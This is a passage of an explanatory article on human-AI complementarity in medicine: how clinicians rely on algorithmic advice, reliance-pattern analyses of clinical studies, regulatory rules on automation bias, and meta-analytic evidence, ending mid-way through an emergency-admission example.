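# Human-AI complementarity: how experts use algorithmic advice, and whether explanations and context help

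## What complementarity means and why explanations are expected to help

Human-AI complementarity means that a person helped by an algorithm decides more accurately than either would alone. It comes up most often in medicine, where software analyzes scans, estimates risks and suggests diagnoses, and a clinician makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might be looking at a chest X-ray on which the software has marked a small spot in the upper right lung as probable cancer and recommended a CT scan. The radiologist thinks the spot looks like an old scar, and has to choose between the two readings before anyone knows which is right.

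### Advice, reliance and the joint result

The software's mark on the X-ray is *advice*, meaning an algorithm's output on a case that a person sees before making the final decision. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, as when the spot is cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, as when the spot is a scar and the radiologist accepts the mark. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

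*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses a narrower definition of appropriate reliance. It counts only cases where the person started out wrong and followed correct advice, or started out right and ignored wrong advice. This makes sense because a radiologist who agreed with the software from the start has not shown any skill at using it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where an expert who was wrong accepts correct advice, which most people would call appropriate reliance.

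All of these words describe single decisions. Complementarity describes the average over many. Ferrario and colleagues compare three error rates on the same set of cases, and complementarity holds when

error(person with algorithm) < min( error(person alone), error(algorithm alone) ).

Campagner and colleagues call complementarity *synergy*, which requires the final decisions to be more accurate than both the algorithm's and the unaided person's. They use *augmentation* for decisions that are more accurate than the unaided person's, even if the algorithm alone would do better.

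Suppose the radiologist alone is right on 84 of 100 X-rays and the software alone on 90. Both are right on 78 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 18, where the software is right 12 times and the radiologist 6. If the radiologist sees the software's advice and settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she will be right on about 87 X-rays. This is augmentation because she does better than she would alone, but it isn't complementarity because she would have been more accurate following the software every time. To get more than 90 right, she has to pick the right side in at least 13 of the 18 disagreements.

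Complementarity is a demanding but incomplete standard. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor performers can meet it by doing less badly together than either does alone. Nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known, so it cannot help a radiologist decide what to do about the current patient. A good average can hide a group of patients for whom the pairing does worse. The yes-or-no definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the time, effort and training required. Ferrario and colleagues would treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, not as the gold standard. Augmentation is sometimes undervalued. Where no hospital will let software decide alone, the realistic alternative is the unaided clinician, and doing better than that clinician benefits patients.

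### The formula and the broken leg

Doubts about the expert's contribution are older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after release from prison. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

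Campagner and colleagues formalize this as a condition they call Meehl's postulate. It requires the algorithm to be better than the person both at detecting the disease when it is present and at ruling it out when it is absent. This is stricter than being better on average. Software could have a higher overall score than a radiologist because it is very good at clearing healthy patients, but still miss more cancers. The postulate would then fail, and the radiologist could fairly clearly help by catching cancers the software misses.

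Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. In the formal version, "broken leg" cases are those in which the person is right and the algorithm is wrong, and Campagner and colleagues describe them as relatively uncommon. Their rarity limits how often a person should overrule the algorithm. In the invented example, the software is right in two out of three disagreements, so a radiologist who always overrules it will reject two correct answers for every error corrected.

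A radiologist may know a decisive fact that the software doesn't. For example, an X-ray from six years ago might show the same spot, unchanged, while the software looked only at today's image. Facts like this are *context*, meaning information beyond the advice and its explanation. Context can be about the patient, as the old X-ray is, or about the model, such as its reliability, inputs and limits.

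### Early demands for reasons

Medical software that could give reasons for its advice dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN. This expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. A physician could ask why MYCIN needed a particular fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the relevant if-then rules in English. Those were the same rules it had run, so the explanation could hardly differ from the reasoning.

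In a 1981 survey of physicians' attitudes to computer consultants, Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, found that physicians rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions as the most important of the capabilities listed. The survey is good evidence of what would make doctors willing to use such a system. It could not show that explanations would improve doctors' decisions, though people have often confused willingness to use a system with better decisions since.

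Most current medical AI has no explicit rules that could be printed as an explanation. A neural network turns an image into a score using millions of numerical weights, so developers have to add a separate method to produce a reason a person can read.

### The argument for explanations

An *explanation* is anything that comes with the advice to indicate why the algorithm gave it, such as a heat map (a colored overlay on the regions that counted most), a set of similar past cases or a paragraph of written reasoning. The argument that explanations will improve decisions is a chain:

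1. The expert reads the reason along with the advice.
2. The expert checks the reason against what they know about the disease and the patient.
3. When the advice is wrong, the reason tends to be bad as well, and the expert notices.
4. The expert overrides the bad advice and keeps the good.

If the heat map highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film instead of the lung, the radiologist can see that the software relied on something irrelevant and dismiss the warning. If it highlights the spot's ragged border, which radiologists associate with cancer, the radiologist has reason to reconsider whether the spot is a scar.

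A radiologist who knows only the two overall scores, 84 and 90, can do no better than always follow the software, which yields 90. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that a fixed rule for combining the two judgments generally cannot achieve complementarity if it uses only the overall accuracy of each. To do better, the radiologist needs a signal that varies from case to case and separates the 6 disagreements in which the radiologist is right from the 12 in which the software is right, and an explanation might provide it.

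It might also not be, since the chain can break in several places.

**The explanation may misstate the model.** A heat map only approximates how the network produced its score, so the region it highlights may not be what drove the score. A language model can also write a plausible rationale that had little to do with how it arrived at the answer. When an explanation is wrong in this way, a radiologist who carefully checks it is evaluating a reason the software did not use.

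**The expert may be unable to judge the explanation.** Sometimes the expert lacks the training or the time. A reason can also look fine when the advice is wrong. A heat map centered on the spot shows which area the software relied on but not how it classified what was there, and the map would highlight the same place for a scar as for a tumor. When the advice is right but the reason looks odd, an expert who judges the advice by its reason will rely on it too little. Broken-leg cases are particularly difficult because the stated reason may be sound given the model's inputs, but those inputs lack an important fact. An explanation helps with that only if it shows the expert which inputs the model used, so that the expert can notice that the old X-ray was not among them.

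**An explanation may persuade the expert whether or not the advice is right.** People can take the mere presence of a reason as a sign of quality and check the advice less than they would have without one. They then follow more of both the right and the wrong advice. This failure is easy to mistake for success because, when software is right 90 times in 100, almost anything that makes a radiologist follow it more often will raise the radiologist's score, even if it doesn't help the radiologist tell good advice from bad. But general compliance can only raise the score toward 90, and scoring higher requires recognizing which advice is wrong.

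### How regulators use the argument

In the United States the argument helps decide which software counts as a medical device in the first place. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts the history: in 2016 Congress, through the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and on January 6, 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on how to read the exemption. The agency issued another version three weeks later, on January 29, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) in that version is the current text. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

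- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

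The last condition puts the chain described in the previous section into law. Congress assumed that a clinician who can check the reasons for a recommendation is a sufficient safeguard, so the FDA does not need to oversee the software. The X-ray software remains under oversight, however good its explanations, because it analyzes an image. The FDA gives the example of a program that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist then revises and finalizes. The agency does not intend to regulate this program as a device, but the same program stays under oversight if it also analyzes the image to produce the findings.

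The agency mostly recommends showing the clinician context. It asks for the intended use and patient population, the inputs and their required quality, a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and a notice of any missing or corrupted data for the patient. It comes closest to asking for an explanation of a particular recommendation when it suggests that clinicians should see how the logic applied to the patient, for instance which entries in the record matched which criteria in a guideline. MYCIN could have provided this, but it would be harder to do with a neural network.

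The FDA also recognizes that the chain can break when clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything, so in its view software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the last condition. A program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking can stay outside the agency's enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The agency links this concern to automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came). On this point it cites only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems, which is thin support for an idea so central to its reasoning. The agency also does not ask developers to show that clinicians catch wrong advice, and notes only that some "may need to perform usability testing." The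 guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

The European Union puts the argument to a different use. Its AI Act does not exempt software that people can check. It requires that people be able to check any system it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the human-oversight rule as it stood on July 27, 2026. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people who oversee them to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

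- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available interpretation tools
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it

The provider can build some of the measures into the product and may leave others to the deployer, in this case the hospital. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of singling it out. The Act requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias, and people who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it.

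None of this applies to medical AI yet. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI-enabled device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which covers the vast majority of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed the high-risk rules for such products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems in other listed areas come under the rules on December 2, 2027. Devices on the market before the rules apply to them need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

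The EU may also narrow this duty before it takes effect. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on requirements including Article 14 where product law already protects people equally well, and the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the details. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. That reform was still open in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Anyone designing a tool for the European market should check both before relying on the text of Article 14.

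American rules are also changing for medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), an FDA discussion paper would rank risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter. In response, groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the clinician as the safeguard, since a radiologist may be able to judge a single mark on an X-ray but cannot find out from the reading room how often the software is wrong.

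## Measuring whether expert and algorithm do better together

A hospital can measure how often its software is wrong by running it on past X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. It can use the same X-rays to test whether the software's advice helps radiologists, if it records three accuracies: the radiologists' alone, the software's alone, and the radiologists' with the advice.

A study needs to report the algorithm's own accuracy, even when nobody plans to let it decide alone, because without that figure the study can show augmentation at most. In one study, cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, Italy, read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with advice. In another, endoscopists from five countries classified colon lesions on video and were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with advice. The ECG readers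 gained more, but their algorithm alone was right 70% of the time, so they would have done better by copying every diagnosis it gave. Only the endoscopists reached complementarity, because their accuracy with advice was higher than both their own accuracy alone and the algorithm's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recount in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*.

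The algorithm's accuracy can depend on how the evaluator scores it. The colon study is *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, by Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022). Their software put a label on the video that could change from frame to frame or show no prediction, so they asked the endoscopists what they took its diagnosis to be. The software's 73% accuracy counts every "uncertain" or unnoticed output as an error. Without those outputs, its accuracy is 85%, but this can't be fairly compared with the 80.2% that endoscopists achieved with advice, because the 80.2% includes cases that the 85% leaves out. When an automatic rule read the labels instead, the software scored 79.3% with "uncertain" counted as an error, less than one point below the endoscopists with advice. The size of their advantage therefore depends on the scoring method, which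 an evaluator should choose before seeing the results.

### Eight reliance patterns

Three averages can settle whether complementarity occurred but give little idea why. For that, the evaluator has to keep the results case by case. Campagner and colleagues sort every decision into one of eight *reliance patterns*, according to whether the expert's first judgment, the advice and the final decision were each right (1) or wrong (0). Two of the three had worked on earlier versions, including the one in Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. These are their counts for the two studies:

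| Pattern | First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What the expert did | ECG | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | kept a right answer that the advice supported | 415 | 6,464 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | dropped a right answer that the advice supported | 0 | 173 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | rejected wrong advice | 71 | 954 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 12 | 540 |
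| 011 | wrong | right | right | accepted a correction | 71 | 827 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | rejected a correction | 102 | 251 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | found the answer despite wrong advice | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | stayed wrong along with the advice | 168 | 1,126 |

On 173 of the 840 ECG decisions, the reader's first judgment was wrong and the advice was right. The readers stayed wrong on 102 of them. On another 83, the reader was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the readers switched to a wrong answer on only 12. So these readers made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Either the first judgment or the advice was right on 671 decisions, so a reader who always chose correctly between them would have scored 80%.

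In the Siena study, described in *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), 21 readers typed a diagnosis for each of 20 ECGs, saw a diagnosis presented as an algorithm's and could revise their own, then read a written explanation and could revise again. The 840 decisions presumably count each of these 420 readings twice, once per revision. The researchers prepared the advice themselves, without an actual algorithm. They made it right on 70% of the ECGs, including all of the first five so that readers would not start out distrustful. The baseline is a little uncertain, because *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) gives 54% for the unaided readers, not 59%. The lower figure would make the gain from advice larger but would not bring anyone past 70%.

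The table requires each expert to record a judgment before seeing the advice. Another 23 readers in Siena saw the advice together with the tracing, so they recorded no independent first judgment and these counts exclude them. They did better than the 21 readers included.

In the colon study, 418 decisions fall into patterns 110 and 001, compared with one for the ECGs. An endoscopist has little reason to drop a right answer because the software agrees with it. These changes more likely arose because the unaided and aided readings were at least two weeks apart, and people do not always give the same answer twice. The same inconsistency probably explains some of the 827 accepted corrections and 540 abandoned right answers. The unaided reading always came first, so practice may also account for part of the improvement, though nobody told the endoscopists the right answers in between.

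### When complementarity holds

Campagner and colleagues' main theorem rests on an assumption they call Agreement: whenever the expert's first judgment and the advice coincide, the final decision is the same. The expert then has a choice to make only in disagreements. Under Agreement, complementarity holds exactly when both of these inequalities do:

Pr(101) > Pr(010): experts who keep their own judgment against the advice are right more often than wrong.

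Pr(011) > Pr(100): experts who switch to the advice are right more often than wrong.

Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. The proof takes a few lines of subtraction:

1. The final decision is right in the four patterns that end in 1, so its accuracy is Pr(001) + Pr(011) + Pr(101) + Pr(111).
2. The advice is right in the four patterns with 1 in the middle, so the algorithm's accuracy is Pr(010) + Pr(011) + Pr(110) + Pr(111).
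3. Subtracting, the lead over the algorithm is Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).
4. By the same steps, the lead over the unaided expert is Pr(011) − Pr(100) + Pr(001) − Pr(110).
5. Agreement rules out patterns 001 and 110. What remains of each lead is one of the two differences above, and complementarity requires both to be positive.

In practice, checking one inequality is usually enough. If the algorithm is more accurate than the expert, any combination of the two that beats the algorithm also beats the expert, so only Pr(101) > Pr(010) needs checking. If the expert is more accurate, only Pr(011) > Pr(100) needs checking.

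The ECG readers kept their own judgment in 173 disagreements and were right in 71 of them, which fails the first inequality. They switched to the advice in 83 disagreements and were right in 71, which satisfies the second. (These totals match the earlier 173 and 83 only because patterns 101 and 011 happen to have the same count.) The endoscopists kept their own judgment in 1,205 disagreements and were right in 954, and they switched in 1,367 and were right in 827.

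Real experts do not always satisfy Agreement, but steps 3 and 4 hold without it. Complementarity then requires both differences to exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net loss from abandoning shared answers. In 16 of 288 decisions, orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays abandoned a correct answer that the software shared, and in 10 they corrected a shared error, for a net loss of 6. The two differences were 36 and 33 decisions, so both were well above that loss.

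The theorem is true of any set of decisions, so no study could confirm or refute it. Nor can it be used to predict whether a new pairing will work. But when joint accuracy falls short, an evaluator can use it to see whether the experts kept their own answers when they should have switched to the algorithm's, or switched when they should have kept their own.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

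Campagner and colleagues applied the patterns to seven studies in which clinicians judged first and then decided with advice. Three reached complementarity.

| Task | Expert | Algorithm | Together | Corrections rejected (010) | Right answers given up (100) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not reached** | | | | | | |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 | 21 | simulated |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 | 12 | simulated |
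| Bleeding potential, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 | 75 | simulated |
| Inflammatory lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 | 61 | simulated |
| **Reached** | | | | | | |
| Ulcerative colitis activity, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 | 141 | simulated |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 | 5 | real |
| Colon lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 | 540 | real |

In all four failures, the algorithm was more accurate than the experts. Even with its advice, the experts did worse than the algorithm because they were wrong more often than right when they rejected that advice. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong algorithm makes people rely on it too much, so they stop catching its errors and the pair loses what the human could have added.

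Their own counts fit this story badly and suggest that the clinicians deferred too little. Across the four failures, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,339 times and switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice 169 times. The knee radiologists changed their answer in only 67 of 507 disagreements. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial "self-anchoring bias", the tendency to stick to one's first answer, in MRI decisions.

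A simpler explanation is that, when the algorithm is right in most disagreements, an expert who resists its advice is usually resisting a correction. The ECG readers had some sense of when to resist, since they kept their answer in 86% of the disagreements in which they were right and 59% of those in which the algorithm was right. But they were right in only 83 disagreements and the algorithm was right in 173, so they kept about 71 right answers and about 102 wrong ones.

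In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians accepted 34% of the corrections they were offered and gave up 22% of the right answers that the advice contradicted. The ECG readers accepted 41% and gave up 14%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, yet only the colitis group reached complementarity. The colitis clinicians started out ahead of their algorithm and had to improve on their own 83%, while the ECG readers started eleven points behind theirs and had to close that gap before they could beat it. Failing to reach complementarity therefore doesn't show that the experts used the advice badly.

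This evidence doesn't rule out the trap. Asking experts for a judgment before showing them the advice may make them less likely to defer to it, and clinicians who see the advice at the outset, or who have used good software for years, might well stop looking for its mistakes. To test for that, a study would have to vary how good the algorithm is while keeping the task and the experts the same, which none of the seven studies did.

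Five of the seven studies used simulated advice, including all four that failed to reach complementarity. Simulation lets researchers fix the accuracy, but they also determine which cases the advice gets wrong. If experts get the same cases wrong, neither can correct much of the other's work. Both studies with real software reached complementarity, which is encouraging, but in both the software was also no more accurate than the experts, so it's impossible to tell which of these two factors mattered. The X-ray result is the most striking, at nine points above the better party, but it has the least data behind it. *Five Degrees of Separation* describes 16 orthopedists and 18 images, which matches the 288 decisions (Campagner and colleagues give 7 and 12, which does not). In one of the failures, on inflammatory lesions, the clinicians finished only 21 decisions behind the algorithm out of 4,480,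 and a slightly different set of videos might have reversed the result.

The colon study offers the best clue to how experts can choose correctly between their own judgment and an algorithm's. Reverberi and colleagues asked the endoscopists to rate their confidence in their own diagnoses and the software's apparent confidence. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy in both cases. Unaided diagnoses were right 64% of the time when the endoscopists' confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high. For the software's diagnoses, accuracy rose from 67% to 91% across the same range of ratings. When the endoscopists disagreed with the software, they adopted its answer 28% of the time if they rated its confidence very low and 89% if they rated it very high. The software displayed no explanation or confidence score, and the endoscopists apparently judged its confidence by how steadily one label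 stayed on the screen. But the study didn't test a display without flickering labels, so it can't show that they caused the gain. Advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61% among less experienced endoscopists and 15% among experts.

### Why appropriate reliance is a different test

It would be natural to expect that experts who rely on advice appropriately will reach complementarity, and that those who don't will not. Neither is true in general. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance over a set of decisions by two inequalities of its own: Pr(011) > Pr(010), so that experts accept more corrections than they reject, and Pr(101) > Pr(100), so that they reject wrong advice more often than they give in to it. These use the same four patterns as the conditions for complementarity but pair them differently, as the colitis counts show:

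| | Advice right, first judgment wrong | Advice wrong, first judgment right |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert switched to the advice** | 174 (pattern 011) | 141 (pattern 100) |
| **Expert kept the first judgment** | 345 (pattern 010) | 494 (pattern 101) |

Appropriate reliance compares the numbers within each column, showing how experts behaved when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Complementarity (under Agreement) compares the numbers within each row, showing how often experts were right when they switched and when they held out. The colitis group failed in the left column, rejecting 345 corrections and accepting 174. But its members were right more often than wrong in both rows, by 174 to 141 when they switched and 494 to 345 when they held out, and they finished more accurate than either the experts or the algorithm alone.

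An expert can also rely on software appropriately and still score lower than the software alone. The invented radiologist's software is right in 12 of its 18 disagreements with her. Suppose she accepts 7 of those 12 corrections and keeps her own answer on 4 of the 6 X-rays where she was right. Her reliance is appropriate by both inequalities. But counting the 78 X-rays that both got right, her final score is 78 + 7 + 4 = 89, one short of the software's 90.

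The two tests coincide when experts reject corrections as often as they abandon right answers, because Pr(010) and Pr(100) are then interchangeable in the inequalities. Campagner and colleagues prove that one test implies the other under several further conditions. It is better to report the four counts when judging a set-up, because a single "appropriate reliance" score can be low for a pairing that works and high for one that doesn't.

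### Relying too little, or on the wrong cases

An expert can lose accuracy by following advice too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. These two problems have different remedies, and counting errors does not distinguish them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Researchers conclude that people under-relied on the algorithm because joint accuracy was below the algorithm's, then conclude that people over-relied because most of the individual errors came from accepting wrong advice.

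Their solution is to define reliance as a rate. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the expert goes with the advice, and it is too high or too low only in comparison with the level that an ideal decision-maker would choose. (This is a different use of "over-reliance" from the case-by-case one.) The method compares the experts' actual score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the score of the expert alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.
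- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both judgments and always picks the judgment more likely to be right.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when obliged to follow the advice exactly as often as the real experts did.

Two losses follow, both as fractions of what there was to gain:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

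discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

If the two add up to less than 1, the experts reached complementarity. The scores can be plain accuracy or can weight errors by severity, so that a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm.

Guo and colleagues did not analyze medical data, but their method can be applied roughly to the ECG counts. The baseline is the algorithm's 588 right answers out of 840. The benchmark, set with hindsight, is the 671 answers that the reader, the algorithm or both got right. The readers followed the advice in 83 of 256 disagreements, or 32%, when the ideal level was 68%. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it 83 times would have done so only where it corrected an error, and would have scored 581. The readers scored 558. The gap between baseline and benchmark is also 83, so reliance loss is 90/83, or 1.08,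 and discrimination loss is 23/83, or 0.28. Most of the readers' loss came from following the advice too seldom.

For the endoscopists, the same calculation gives a reliance loss of 0.27 and a discrimination loss of 0.40. They followed the software in 53% of disagreements, somewhat more than the ideal 42%, but their bigger problem was following it in the wrong ones. Telling the ECG readers plainly how accurate the algorithm is might have helped them a good deal. The endoscopists already had a rough sense of when to trust the software, so a clearer signal on each lesion looks more promising for them.

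The hindsight benchmark is generous because it assumes someone could have known every time whether the expert or the algorithm was right. Guo and colleagues also compute a more cautious version, which groups similar cases and gives the ideal decision-maker only the average for each group. Their conclusions hold under both versions.

They reanalyzed three online experiments with members of the public. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help and reached complementarity, but explanations brought no improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this caused almost none of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which explanations are meant to reduce but did not significantly reduce.

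In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on it. No display could therefore have produced much complementarity. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who judged before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it straight away.

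Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are hard to treat separately, since a change that reduces one will probably affect the other. The method also does not distinguish between two possible causes of discrimination loss, misjudging the algorithm's chance of being right and misjudging one's own. Finally, the method assumes that the expert ends up choosing one judgment or the other, which is not true of a cardiologist who estimates a patient's risk at 10%, sees the software's 30% and settles on 20%.

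## Checking whether each has something to add

An algorithm's advice can help an expert only a little if both fail on the same cases, however well the expert uses it. A hospital can check for this before it decides how to display the advice or trains anyone. It needs only the answers that its radiologists and the software gave separately on the same past X-rays.

The expert can contribute by having information the software lacks, such as the X-ray from six years ago that it never received, or by making different errors. Given the same image, for example, radiologists might overlook faint spots behind a rib while the software mistakes old scars for tumors. A gain from different information may not last, because the hospital can often give the software what it was missing.

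### The ceiling

Suppose that the expert and the software are each right on 80% of cases, and that the final answer has to be one of theirs. An expert who always chose the right answer when either had it would be wrong only where both were wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the software is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the expert gets wrong than on the rest, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and this expert would be right on 96%. If both are wrong on 15% of cases, the expert would be right on only 85%.

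Experts and software often err on the same cases, since a hard case tends to be hard for everyone. In the colon study, the endoscopists' first judgment was wrong on 23% of decisions and the software was wrong on 27%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6%. Based on the reliance patterns, the actual figure was 13%. The ceiling was therefore 87% rather than 94%, which makes the 80% that the endoscopists reached with advice look better.

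### How many right answers an expert can afford to overrule

A perfect chooser never overrules a right answer, but real experts do, and the more accurate the software, the more this matters. Take software that is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. An expert who fixes half of its 50 errors adds 25 right answers. Overruling 25 of the 950 right answers, or about 2.6%, cancels the whole gain, and overruling any more makes the pair less accurate than the software alone. For software of accuracy *a* and an expert who fixes a share *f* of its errors, the break-even point is

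share of right answers overruled = f × (1 − a) / a.

| Software's accuracy | Break-even share for an expert who fixes half the errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The endoscopists finished with the right answer on 42% of the decisions their software got wrong, and with a wrong answer on 5.5% of those it got right. With software that was right 73% of the time, this clearly improved accuracy. If they had behaved the same way with software that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 92%, lower than the software's own. They might well have deferred more to better software, but they would have had to cut their mistaken overrides by more than half to match its accuracy.

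### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence fits this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

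They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, so that results from different scales could be compared. Combinations averaged −0.23 against the better of the two parties (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss by the usual convention. Against people alone, combinations averaged +0.64, a medium to large gain, so the typical set-up achieved augmentation without complementarity.

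The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the researchers used the same design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points below the AI alone.

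Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That may be true, but the split would probably appear even if it weren't, because people who overrule a much stronger AI usually replace a right answer, as with the supposed dominance trap. Nobody randomly assigned people to stronger or weaker AI across these experiments, so we can't tell from the split which explanation is correct.

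Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between experiments, so Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay them less attention. This is fair for explanations in general, but the analysis grouped every kind together, and a kind that helped could have cancelled out one that harmed. They also had too few studies to test whether explanations work with some types of AI and not others. They did not examine outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each decision, but a later re-analysis did.

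These results may apply only partly to a hospital today. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as in much of diagnosis, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the set-ups. But the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. About 10% of the effect sizes came from creation tasks such as writing text or making images. Those averaged +0.19, which was significantly higher than the average for decision tasks but not clearly above zero.

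The AI systems are old too, so we can learn little from experiments published by mid-2023 about software that takes a history, orders tests and argues for a diagnosis. The link between relative strength and the benefit of combining human and AI judgments should still hold. As software improves, the AI will be the stronger party on more tasks, and combinations lost accuracy on tasks of that kind.

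### Testing whether the expert knows something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know things the algorithm doesn't take into account. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a test for such knowledge and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to the hospital within 30 days.

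| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions right | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
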